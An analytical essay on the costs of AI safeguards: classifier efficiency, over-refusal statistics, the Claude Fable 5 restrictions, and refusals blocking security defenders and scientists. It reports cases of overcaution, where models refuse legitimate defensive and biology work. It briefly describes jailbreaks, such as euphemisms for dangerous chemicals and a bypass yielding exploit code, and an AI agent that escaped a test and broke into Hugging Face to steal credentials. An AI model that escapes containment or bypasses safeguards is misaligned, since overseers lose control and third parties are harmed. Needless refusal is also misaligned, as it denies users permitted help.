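Anthropic's weapons classifiers now take much less computing to run than they once did. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

The latest version needs 3.5% as much computing as the system it replaced. If that system added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one adds less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues first cut the safeguard's computing to 27.8% of the old level by using newer, more efficient classifiers in two stages, so that a small one screens every conversation and a larger one checks only what the small one flags. They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's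 internal activity into a danger score, which reduced computing by a further factor of about eight. The probe needs almost no extra computing because it uses activity the model has already produced. It scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

Compared like for like, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the paper's own version of the previous system on real traffic to 0.05%. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger drop because it uses the 0.38% rate from 2025. Two designs the researchers tried along the way blocked even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and testers found ways around them more often. All these rates include blocked harmful queries, so the share of harmless queries blocked is lower still.

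*PGuard* also reads the model's own activity, and it slowed the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.8% to 2.3%. Running a second large model as a guard can raise the total cost to up to 2.7 times that of the unguarded model.

Some classifiers write out their reasoning before deciding, which makes the user wait. One such system makes the best case that a prompt is innocent, then the best case that it is harmful, and then compares them. This is a promising way to reduce over-refusal. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a model to carry out these steps internally. It ran 19.4 times faster than the original system when handling one prompt at a time. It was more accurate in six of nine comparisons and at most 1.5 points less accurate in the others.

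The computing power that narrow classifiers need therefore no longer looks like a strong objection to them. Checks that use little computing power can even reduce over-refusal, because they leave developers enough to check the flagged cases again. In one test, a version of PGuard flagged 0.215% of the answers to Alpaca's harmless instructions. A slower reasoning model then reviewed the flagged answers and left only 16 blocked, or 0.056% of the total. This second check removed about three-quarters of the false alarms, though it couldn't catch anything harmful that the first had missed.

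### Users of African languages

Speakers of some languages get less from a model and less protection from its safeguards. Azime and colleagues tested safeguards in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They built scenarios around local conditions in each country, such as ethnic tensions and access to health care, and wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for most scenarios. Native speakers checked and labeled the prompts. Because the harmless and harmful prompts share a setting, a classifier can't do well by flagging every mention of a sensitive subject.

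Nearly half of the specialized safety classifiers scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, on a scale that combines missed harmful prompts and flagged harmless ones. Half the prompts were harmful, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones. One product could therefore block a Hausa speaker's harmless requests while another has little protection against harmful ones.

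The leading commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds, but their answers could still be worse in the African languages than in English. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7% for safety in the African languages and 98.8% in English, but its scores for language quality were further apart, at 86.2% and 99.0%. The gap in language quality was much wider for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, which scored 8.4% in the African languages and 74.1% in English.

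Poor language skills can make a model look safer than it is. Azime and colleagues often found that a model gave no harmful help because its answer was garbled or incomplete, which they call "incidental non-assistance". The model hadn't recognized the danger, so it may start helping attackers once its language improves. People with innocent questions get the same useless text, but refusal counts don't include these failures. Loosening safeguards wouldn't fix them because safeguards didn't cause them.

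Training Tiny Aya Earth on refusals and helpful answers in these languages made it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, raising its score from 75.5% to 86.8%. The researchers also built small classifiers that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, so a local company might be able to afford one. For these users, better classifiers would do more good than a looser threshold, which would let through even more of the harm that some systems already miss.

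### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI's safe-completions approach is based on the idea that a harmless question can sound dangerous and that a model can give a safe answer even to a harmful one. The company reported that the approach made its models more helpful and their remaining safety failures less severe.

Classifiers can also judge the answer instead of the question. All five in the table flagged fewer harmless WildChat conversations this way, with Qwen3Guard-Gen's rate falling from 13.0% to 3.9%. But PolyGuard's rate on XSTest rose from 3.8% to 21.8%.

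A classifier that reads only the answer also misses some attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the question. Their solution was a classifier that reads the question and follows the answer as the model writes it. Compared with the previous pair of classifiers, which read the question and the answer separately, it cut the refusal rate on real traffic from 0.073% to 0.038%, and testers found serious weaknesses about half as often. It also needed 50% more computing, so the researchers then looked for designs that needed less.

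In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) describe OutGuard, a classifier for models that take images as well as text. It uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer will be harmful before the user sees it. If the model is about to refuse or give a warning, OutGuard doesn't intervene.

Li and Zhan tested a rival classifier called LoD, which judged the danger of the question, and retrained it to judge the answer instead. On the LLaVA model, this cut its over-refusal rate from 62.5% to 11.2% but raised its rate of missed harm from 0.3% to 9.5%. OutGuard did better than the retrained LoD on both measures, with 7.5% over-refusal and 5.5% missed harm.

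These figures make the approach look somewhat better than it is. Li and Zhan count a blocked question as over-refusal whenever the model's own answer would have been safe, even if the question was harmful and the model would have refused it. A user loses very little when a classifier blocks a question like that. XSTest avoids this problem because all the prompts in this part of the test are harmless. OutGuard did best on them but still blocked 58% with LLaVA and 63% with another model, Qwen 3.5. The other classifiers blocked between 71% and 100%.

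If a chatbot shows its answer word by word, a classifier that checks the answer may also react too late, after the user has read something harmful. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers it caught were flagged within the first tenth of the text. That is fast enough for a long set of instructions, but perhaps not for a short answer with the dangerous part in its first line.

Developers also try to reduce over-refusal through the guidance they give their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies want their models to behave, both treat needless refusal as a failure rather than a safe default. The effect of this guidance is hard to isolate because developers change many other things between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless requests on coding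 tests related to cybersecurity. It also refused malicious requests much more reliably on those tests.

Developers can also refuse fewer harmless requests from ordinary users by being stricter with suspicious ones. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the threshold for everyone else can be looser. But people flagged by mistake may have many harmless requests refused instead of one, so the average refusal rate could improve while a few honest users fare much worse.

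### Why some rules can't have a perfect guard

Better classifiers can reduce both kinds of error, but for some rules no classifier can eliminate both. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* for a model that can produce any finite text. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They showed that a program can be an exact guard if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether a text breaks it.

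If an algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the rule, the developer can use it as an exact guard. Conversely, an exact guard provides such an algorithm. To check a text, one can search through the model's possible prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, and then see whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any text. So if no algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule, no exact guard can exist.

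An algorithm can perfectly apply many rules, such as a ban on a fixed list of phrases, but often can't do so for rules about what a program will do. One example is a rule against producing any program that deletes a user's files when someone runs it. If someone adds a file-deleting command to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program breaks the rule only if the original one eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish, so no algorithm can apply this rule perfectly. A safeguard that blocks every file-deleting program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

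Guards could still make few mistakes in practice, because the infinitely many errors could all involve programs that nobody would ever write. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, so it doesn't justify a model that refuses more than half of legitimate biology requests. If outputs have a maximum length, an exact guard is possible in principle because it could use a finite list of texts, though nobody could make that list.

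Developers have a reason to control actions as well as text. A monitor that watches a program run can stop it when it tries to delete a file, without having to predict whether it will, and every harmless program can run to the end. Monitoring an AI agent this way could replace some refusals. It works less well for dangerous knowledge, because a monitor can't stop a person from using instructions they have already read.

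Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effects should state a tolerable error rate for a particular kind of use and kind of attacker. Developers and critics would then both have to say how many errors they would accept, so developers couldn't promise that a model will never help anyone cause harm, and critics couldn't demand that it never refuse an innocent person.

### What the blocked answers were worth

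Even a perfect count of blocked harmless requests wouldn't give the size of the loss, because some answers are worth far more than others. In the earlier decision rule, B is the value of a harmless answer and t is the share of that value that users can still get elsewhere. If a safeguard blocks n harmless requests, the total loss is

n × (1 − t) × B,

where B and t are averages for the blocked requests. Over-refusal tests help to estimate n, but they give no information about B or t.

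Suppose a classifier blocks 500 harmless requests in a million, and the users can't get the answers anywhere else. If 495 of the answers were worth $1 each and five were worth $1,000 each, the total loss is $5,495, and the five valuable answers account for 91% of it. A researcher who reviewed 50 of the 500 at random would have about a 59% chance of missing all five, in which case they would estimate the loss at $500. A useful study would need to sample more heavily from scientists, security workers and others whose blocked requests might be valuable.

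Companies already collect some of the necessary data. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested their latest classifier in a shadow deployment, where it recorded what it would have blocked but blocked nothing. A company could ask a sample of the users whose requests were flagged this way what they did with the answers. The sample would leave out people who had stopped asking such questions after earlier refusals, and any requests that existing safeguards had blocked.

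Anthropic could approve a group of life scientists for verified access to Mythos 5.1 and randomly choose which of them start immediately and which first spend a month using Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards. Both groups would be using the same underlying model, so the difference in what they finished that month would directly estimate how much the stricter safeguards reduced their output. The scientists would already have passed the company's checks, so the experiment would add little risk.

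## The restrictions on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer giving up usefulness for safety in a publicly available model. The company explained most of the restrictions when it introduced them, loosened several within three months, and published some figures. Outsiders also ran their own tests.

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners. Fable 5, which has the same weights but far more safeguards, went to everyone else. Its classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Developers who built software on Fable 5 generally got a refusal unless they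 had set up a fallback.

Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Why the first filters were so broad

Anthropic's earlier models had a narrow filter for questions connected with biological weapons. The company no longer trusted this filter, partly because it feared that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. It cited a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without special training, they did better than AI systems built for work on proteins. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous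 virus, and a request for such help needn't mention a weapon.

In the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a model, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. But it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models", and thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team. It therefore sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model, including many that would be useless to such a team.

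In the system card, Anthropic also admitted that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of getting the unrestricted biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't believe such states were making this a priority. A classifier on the public version can't stop someone who has stolen the weights, so the broad filter mainly protects against groups that could use the model effectively but would have to get it as ordinary customers.

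In cybersecurity, Anthropic blocked help with many stages of an attack and added its widest safety margin so far. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. These results suggest that the safeguards were hard to get around, but they don't measure how much damage people would have done without them.

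Anthropic later defended the breadth of the biology filter by saying it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for "weeks or months" while it built a better filter. People who had no interest in biology would then have had to wait for a model that could save them a lot of work. Stripe, a payments company with early access, reported that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

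This is a good argument for releasing a heavily filtered model instead of no model. But Anthropic could also have released Fable 5 with the narrow biology filter from its earlier models. Because that filter wouldn't have caused a delay either, the company has to rely on its estimate of the biological danger to defend the broad one.

### What the launch filters did to ordinary use

Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes fallbacks where the classifier was right, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower.

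The share of requests that fell back was probably much smaller than the share of sessions that did. If each session contained 20 requests and the flags fell at random, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of requests. But one flag in the middle of a long task can spoil more than one answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through harmless work.

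The average also hides large differences between users. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 with the fallback switched on and then recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 went from second place to 94th.

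The two GPQA scores also show how much a fallback can recover. They differ by about 38 percentage points because Opus 4.8 correctly answered questions that Fable 5 had refused. Someone who only wanted exam answers lost very little from the switch, but a developer without a fallback lost correct answers to more than a third of the questions.

Opus 4.8 was a poorer substitute on longer jobs. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

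### The limits that users couldn't see

Anthropic had also limited the use of Fable 5 for building advanced language models. Its examples included the design of AI chips and pipelines for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with such work, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without notifying the user, by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small adjustments to its weights.

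Anthropic disclosed the restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation hadn't mentioned it. But even a researcher who had read the paragraph couldn't tell which answers Anthropic had weakened.

In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get weaker answers. They may well send much more than average, which would lower that share, but limits that affect little traffic overall can still be a serious problem for a few customers.

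Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It also said it was unsure how severe this risk was.

Critics objected within hours, for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, felt that he could no longer trust the model in his own work. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes him calling the company "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, worried about the reputation of AI safety. He wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

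Jeremy Howard again objected to the concentration of power. He said Anthropic had chosen "the opposite of the safe path", because it would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur worried about the effect on medical research and imagined the model "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part of it".

Neyshabur may have exaggerated how far the rule reached. Anthropic said it was aimed only at frontier language models and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. But users couldn't check this because of the secrecy. A medical researcher who got a disappointing answer couldn't know whether Anthropic had weakened it or the model had done badly.

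By the afternoon of June 10, about a day after the release, Anthropic had apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they did in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic explained, in remarks Willison reproduced, that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. The company had therefore given up openness partly to reduce over-refusal. When it reversed the decision, a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

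The hidden version wasted people's time on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse, and it created doubt about other answers. Counting only wrongly flagged requests would leave out both harms and might make the hidden version look better.

The reversal addressed Lambert's main complaint. He had asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier for AI research as it did in other areas, and within days the company began using one. In a note added to his Interconnects essay, he praised the quick change but said it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken". Howard and Neyshabur had less reason to be satisfied, since Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison would have preferred the company to drop it altogether.

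### Nineteen days without the model

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the controls as the first government intervention to take a model away from the general public.

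Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tried could also produce the demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these tests are right, Fable 5 added almost no risk in the reported cases, because anyone could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself while it badly wanted the government to lift the controls, so independent results would be more convincing. A government could also reasonably worry that a method that had exposed harmless material would later expose something worse. Anthropic replied that the method had reached only the safety margin, and that government researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

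Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own evidence, the blocked behavior gave attackers nothing new. H, the harm averted, is therefore close to zero, and the extra false positives are not justified under the earlier decision rule.

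The classifier did help get the model back. The government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension began.

For those 19 days, anyone who would have used Fable 5 had to use a weaker model for the whole session. At a steady level of use, that affected as many sessions as 380 days of fallbacks in 5% of sessions would. Anthropic had good reason to accept a clumsy filter if that would end the suspension. With the filter, users had a worse model than on June 11, before the suspension, but a better one than on June 30, during it.

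Within days of the return, some users complained that the model was blocking basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks more than before. Anthropic said it would spend the coming weeks learning to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests".

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

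- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

The first criterion measures marginal risk, and the Amazon finding would score very low on it if Anthropic's tests are right. With an agreed scale, the government and the company could have argued about the score before anyone lost access. *Fable's Return and Fallout* doubts that governments should intervene in releases at all, but argues that any intervention should follow a predictable process.

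### How Anthropic loosened the filters

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could do more for doctors and nurses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

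The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so total fallbacks fell by less. If biology caused half of the fallbacks in one of Anthropic's products, that product's total would fall by about 43%. In a coding product where biology caused only a tenth, the total would fall by 8.5%, which most users would hardly notice.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% as a reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure covered all biology fallbacks, including those where the classifier had correctly caught something dangerous. The two reductions might be similar, but one doesn't follow from the other.

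People whose biology questions still triggered the classifier also got better answers than in June, because Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and said it had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Fable 5 had blocked requests to search software for vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 allowed them for source code, which programmers write, but still blocked them for compiled programs, which computers run. It also still blocked requests to write exploits. Anthropic reasoned that defenders usually have the source code of their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

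Moving the boundary there was sensible, but it makes the 60% figure hard to interpret. Some of the improvement came from allowing things Anthropic had blocked on purpose, and some from a classifier that made fewer mistakes. Anthropic didn't publish how much came from each. It also gave 60% as the average drop in cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, and some of those interventions may have been correct.

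Anthropic measured false alarms on defensive work by sampling cybersecurity requests that people had sent to Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, then tested how many each classifier would block. Choosing older models with looser rules was a good idea, because Fable 5's own traffic would have left out security workers who had already given up on it. Fable 5.1 blocked far less of this work than Fable 5 but still more than Opus 5.

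Anthropic also tested the new classifiers on harmful cybersecurity requests, and the classifiers got the highest possible score. That is reassuring, but the test was too easy to show whether loosening the rules made them worse at catching harder cases.

One result in the September announcement comes close to a direct measurement of lost usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two have identical weights, so the gap of 5.1 percentage points is probably due mostly to the safeguards, apart from chance. Fable, the public version, had about one-twelfth fewer successes than Mythos, the restricted version. Few programmers do the same mix of tasks as the benchmark, but the comparison is more informative than a count of fallbacks because it includes how well the weaker model did when it took over.

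Anthropic relaxed a less visible safeguard at the same time. In June it had required 30 days' storage of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers objected on privacy grounds. From September, eligible customers could use the models without this storage while Anthropic prepared a system to keep the data under the customer's control. Counts of refusals and fallbacks wouldn't include companies that avoided the models because of the storage rule.

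Customers gave Anthropic a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

The next update, Fable 5.2, changed less for people using the public model. Anthropic released it on November 9 and kept strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The company had recently expanded its verification programs, so more professionals could apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. It also cut the price of both models by a fifth.

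### Was the first setting too strict?

Anthropic measured how often its classifiers fired, but it published no estimate of what the lost work was worth or how much harm the safeguards prevented. It also didn't publish the number of harmless requests behind its percentages. Outsiders therefore can't use the decision rule to determine whether the June settings were justified.

The company could have estimated part of the loss in August by asking doctors and teachers to compare Fable 5's answers with the old fallback model's on a sample of questions that only the June classifier blocked.

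By loosening the filter so quickly, Anthropic seems to admit that the first version was excessive. If it could remove 85% of the biology fallbacks and still catch most of the dangerous requests, the June filter must have blocked many questions for little benefit. Defenders can reply that the strict filter was temporary and so did little harm.

The short duration is a weaker defense than it sounds. A filter that runs for two months instead of a year causes only a sixth of the lost usefulness, but if attackers try at a steady rate, it also prevents only about a sixth of the harm. A filter that isn't worth having for a year therefore usually isn't worth having for two months. Temporary caution makes sense if the first weeks are unusually dangerous, or if the developer uses the time to learn something or build a better filter.

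Anthropic built a better filter, so the strict setting could have been right in June but wrong by August. The table shows how three filters would perform on an invented example of a million biology requests, 10 of them harmful.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter from earlier models | 1,000 | 5 |
| Broad June filter | 900,000 | 10 |
| August filter | 135,000 | 9 |

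In June, only the first two filters exist. The broad one blocks 899,000 more harmless requests to catch five more harmful ones. The weaker model's answer is usually almost as good, so assume each fallback costs the user ten cents on average. The broad filter is then worth using if catching a harmful request prevents more than about $18,000 of expected harm. In August, keeping the June filter instead of the new one would block 765,000 more harmless requests to catch one more harmful one. That is worth it only if the harmful request would have caused more than $76,500 of expected harm.

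If the true figure is between $18,000 and $76,500, Anthropic was right to use the broad filter in June and to replace it in August. If the figure is lower, the June filter was excessive from the start, and if it is higher, Anthropic should have kept that filter. We don't know the real numbers, so we can't tell which is true from the loosening alone.

Critics can also ask why the better filter wasn't ready in June, two months after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. Anthropic could easily have predicted that people would ask about lab results and school biology. The August rewrite took several weeks. If Anthropic could have started it that much earlier without neglecting something more important, it could have spared users much of the frustration without adding risk. The company says that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of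 people working on safeguards, so it may have had few people to spare.

How long the restrictions lasted depended on the user. The public had Fable 5 for about 40 days before the August change, not counting the suspension, so a student asking about cells faced the broad filter only briefly. But a toxicologist who wanted the same model's help with her research in November still had to apply for Mythos. For her, the restriction had lasted five months, and Anthropic could defend it only by showing that the danger was large enough.

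## What refusals cost security defenders, scientists and patients

Anthropic's filters on Fable 5 most affected people whose honest work resembles misuse. Security workers study attacks to stop them, and many medical researchers work with poisons and pathogens. Patients' questions rarely resemble attacks, but developers worry that a bad answer could hurt the patient.

### Defenders who need to study attacks

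In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It used a malicious dataset to run commands on one of the company's servers, then spent a weekend stealing credentials and moving through internal systems. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know that the agent was running on OpenAI technology and had escaped from a test.

Hugging Face's security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI to help work out what an intruder had done. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually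 take days.

Hugging Face didn't say how long the refusals delayed it, so nobody can measure the loss. Switching also kept the credentials mentioned in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clement Delangue was less careful, saying in a Reuters report carried by teiss that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions". Open models are central to Hugging Face's business, so the company's defense of safety measures is more convincing than his complaint.

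In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards now favor attackers. He calls the time defenders lose to refusals the "safety penalty". When a model refuses, an analyst has to do the work by hand, while an attacker can switch to a model that doesn't refuse or remove the safety training from one that does. Bianco thinks this friction was acceptable a few months earlier, when the leading closed models were much better than the open ones. Open models have since mostly caught up, and the newest closed models have stricter safeguards. He wants security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a substitute ready.

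Bianco writes for Talos, Cisco's threat research group. Talos sells emergency help to companies under attack, so it has a commercial interest in fewer refusals and in customers worrying that they are unprepared.

His argument also implies that the penalty is limited. If an open model is nearly as good, a team that has one ready loses only the time it takes to switch. Most of the loss then falls on unprepared teams. Bianco says most organizations are unprepared, since few have Hugging Face's experience of running models.

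Defenders don't always need their own machines, though. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026), the engineer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he works on. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped it. He switched to GLM 5.3, hosted by a provider in the European Union, and that model confirmed the problem, helped him fix it and checked the result.

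Õunapuu is an angry customer giving his side of the story, though he isn't selling a rival product in the post. If his account is accurate, the refusal was probably an error even by Anthropic's rules, because the company says people can patch known problems without special permission. He seems to have lost some time and become quite frustrated, but he still got the fix.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that such cases could drive customers to China's AI companies. Some security researchers say they have already moved to open models. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains that answers are inconsistent and limits change almost daily, even in programs for verified users. He says this pushes serious researchers toward models they can run themselves, such as GLM.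 An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components says Anthropic's tools become almost useless once they detect security work, unless the user is in its verification program.

A handful of interviews can't show how many researchers have moved to open models, and several of the people interviewed make their living finding ways to break into systems. They also have reasons other than refusals for using open models. Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of CrowdFense, finds verification infantilizing, but he prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities because he doesn't want a sensitive flaw to leak into the cloud or end up in a company's training data. He would probably use an open model even if Claude never refused him.

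### How often models refuse defenders

People usually write about the requests that models refuse, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) also counted the ones they answered. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Their 2,390 prompts all came from people doing authorized defensive work in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers.

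The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, refused 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that left out the useful details, so some students got at least a little help.

Refusal rates varied widely by type of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off its weaknesses before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware. They refused no requests to analyze logs, which is what Hugging Face was trying to do when the safeguards blocked it. Hugging Face's log was full of live attack commands, while the students' log questions shared little vocabulary with attacks. The study is good evidence that models refuse honest defenders, but its percentages don't apply to current models, because the three models tested date from 2024 and the newest ones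 have separate classifiers for this kind of material.

Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of the prompts contained such words and that nearly nine in ten refusals involved prompts without them. Telling a model to ignore alarming words would therefore do little to reduce refusals. Campbell and colleagues also found that a prompt's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than its vocabulary and claims of authorization did.

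The models refused students more often when the students said they had permission. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The prompts that mentioned permission might have been harder requests, so the researchers removed the claims of permission from them and tried again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so most of the difference came from the claims themselves.

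A model has some reason to be suspicious of users who say they are defenders. According to the Reuters report, attackers in recent breaches tricked models into thinking they were doing legitimate defense work. A model that believed everyone who made this claim would be easy to fool, but one that becomes more suspicious in response to it is more likely to refuse honest people because they explained what they were doing.

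One way out is to give less weight to the story around a request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much risk that attack would carry
- how much the answer would help a defender
- how often legitimate users would need it
- how technically complex the request is

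Most of these factors correspond to terms in the earlier decision rule. The risk of the attack is part of H, the benefit to defenders is part of B, and the frequency of legitimate use affects p, the chance that the request is harmful. Under this approach, an attacker and a defender who ask for the same thing get the same answer, so the developer has to accept helping some attackers and refusing some defenders. To treat them differently, the developer needs proof from outside the conversation.

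### What drug and vaccine researchers lose

Biologists have a similar problem. Toxicologists study what makes a compound poisonous, often to remove the effect, but someone else could use the same knowledge to strengthen it. Drug designers look for molecules that act powerfully on the body. Like the vaccine research mentioned earlier, this work is dual-use, so Fable 5 still diverts requests for help with it.

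Anthropic's announcements give some idea of what these researchers are missing. The company claims that researchers using Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug discovery about tenfold (HLTH, 2026). *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results that Anthropic obtained with a combination of Mythos and Opus models, while the company was blocking life science research in its most capable model. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to advertise their best results.

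Even if the tenfold figure is right, it doesn't measure how long a refusal delays a scientist, because the scientist can still use a weaker model. Suppose designing a protein takes six months of a ten-year drug program. The strongest model cuts this to 0.6 months, and the weaker model cuts it to 1.2 months. A refusal then delays the scientist by 0.6 months, or about 18 days. If the weaker model doesn't help at all, the delay is 5.4 months.

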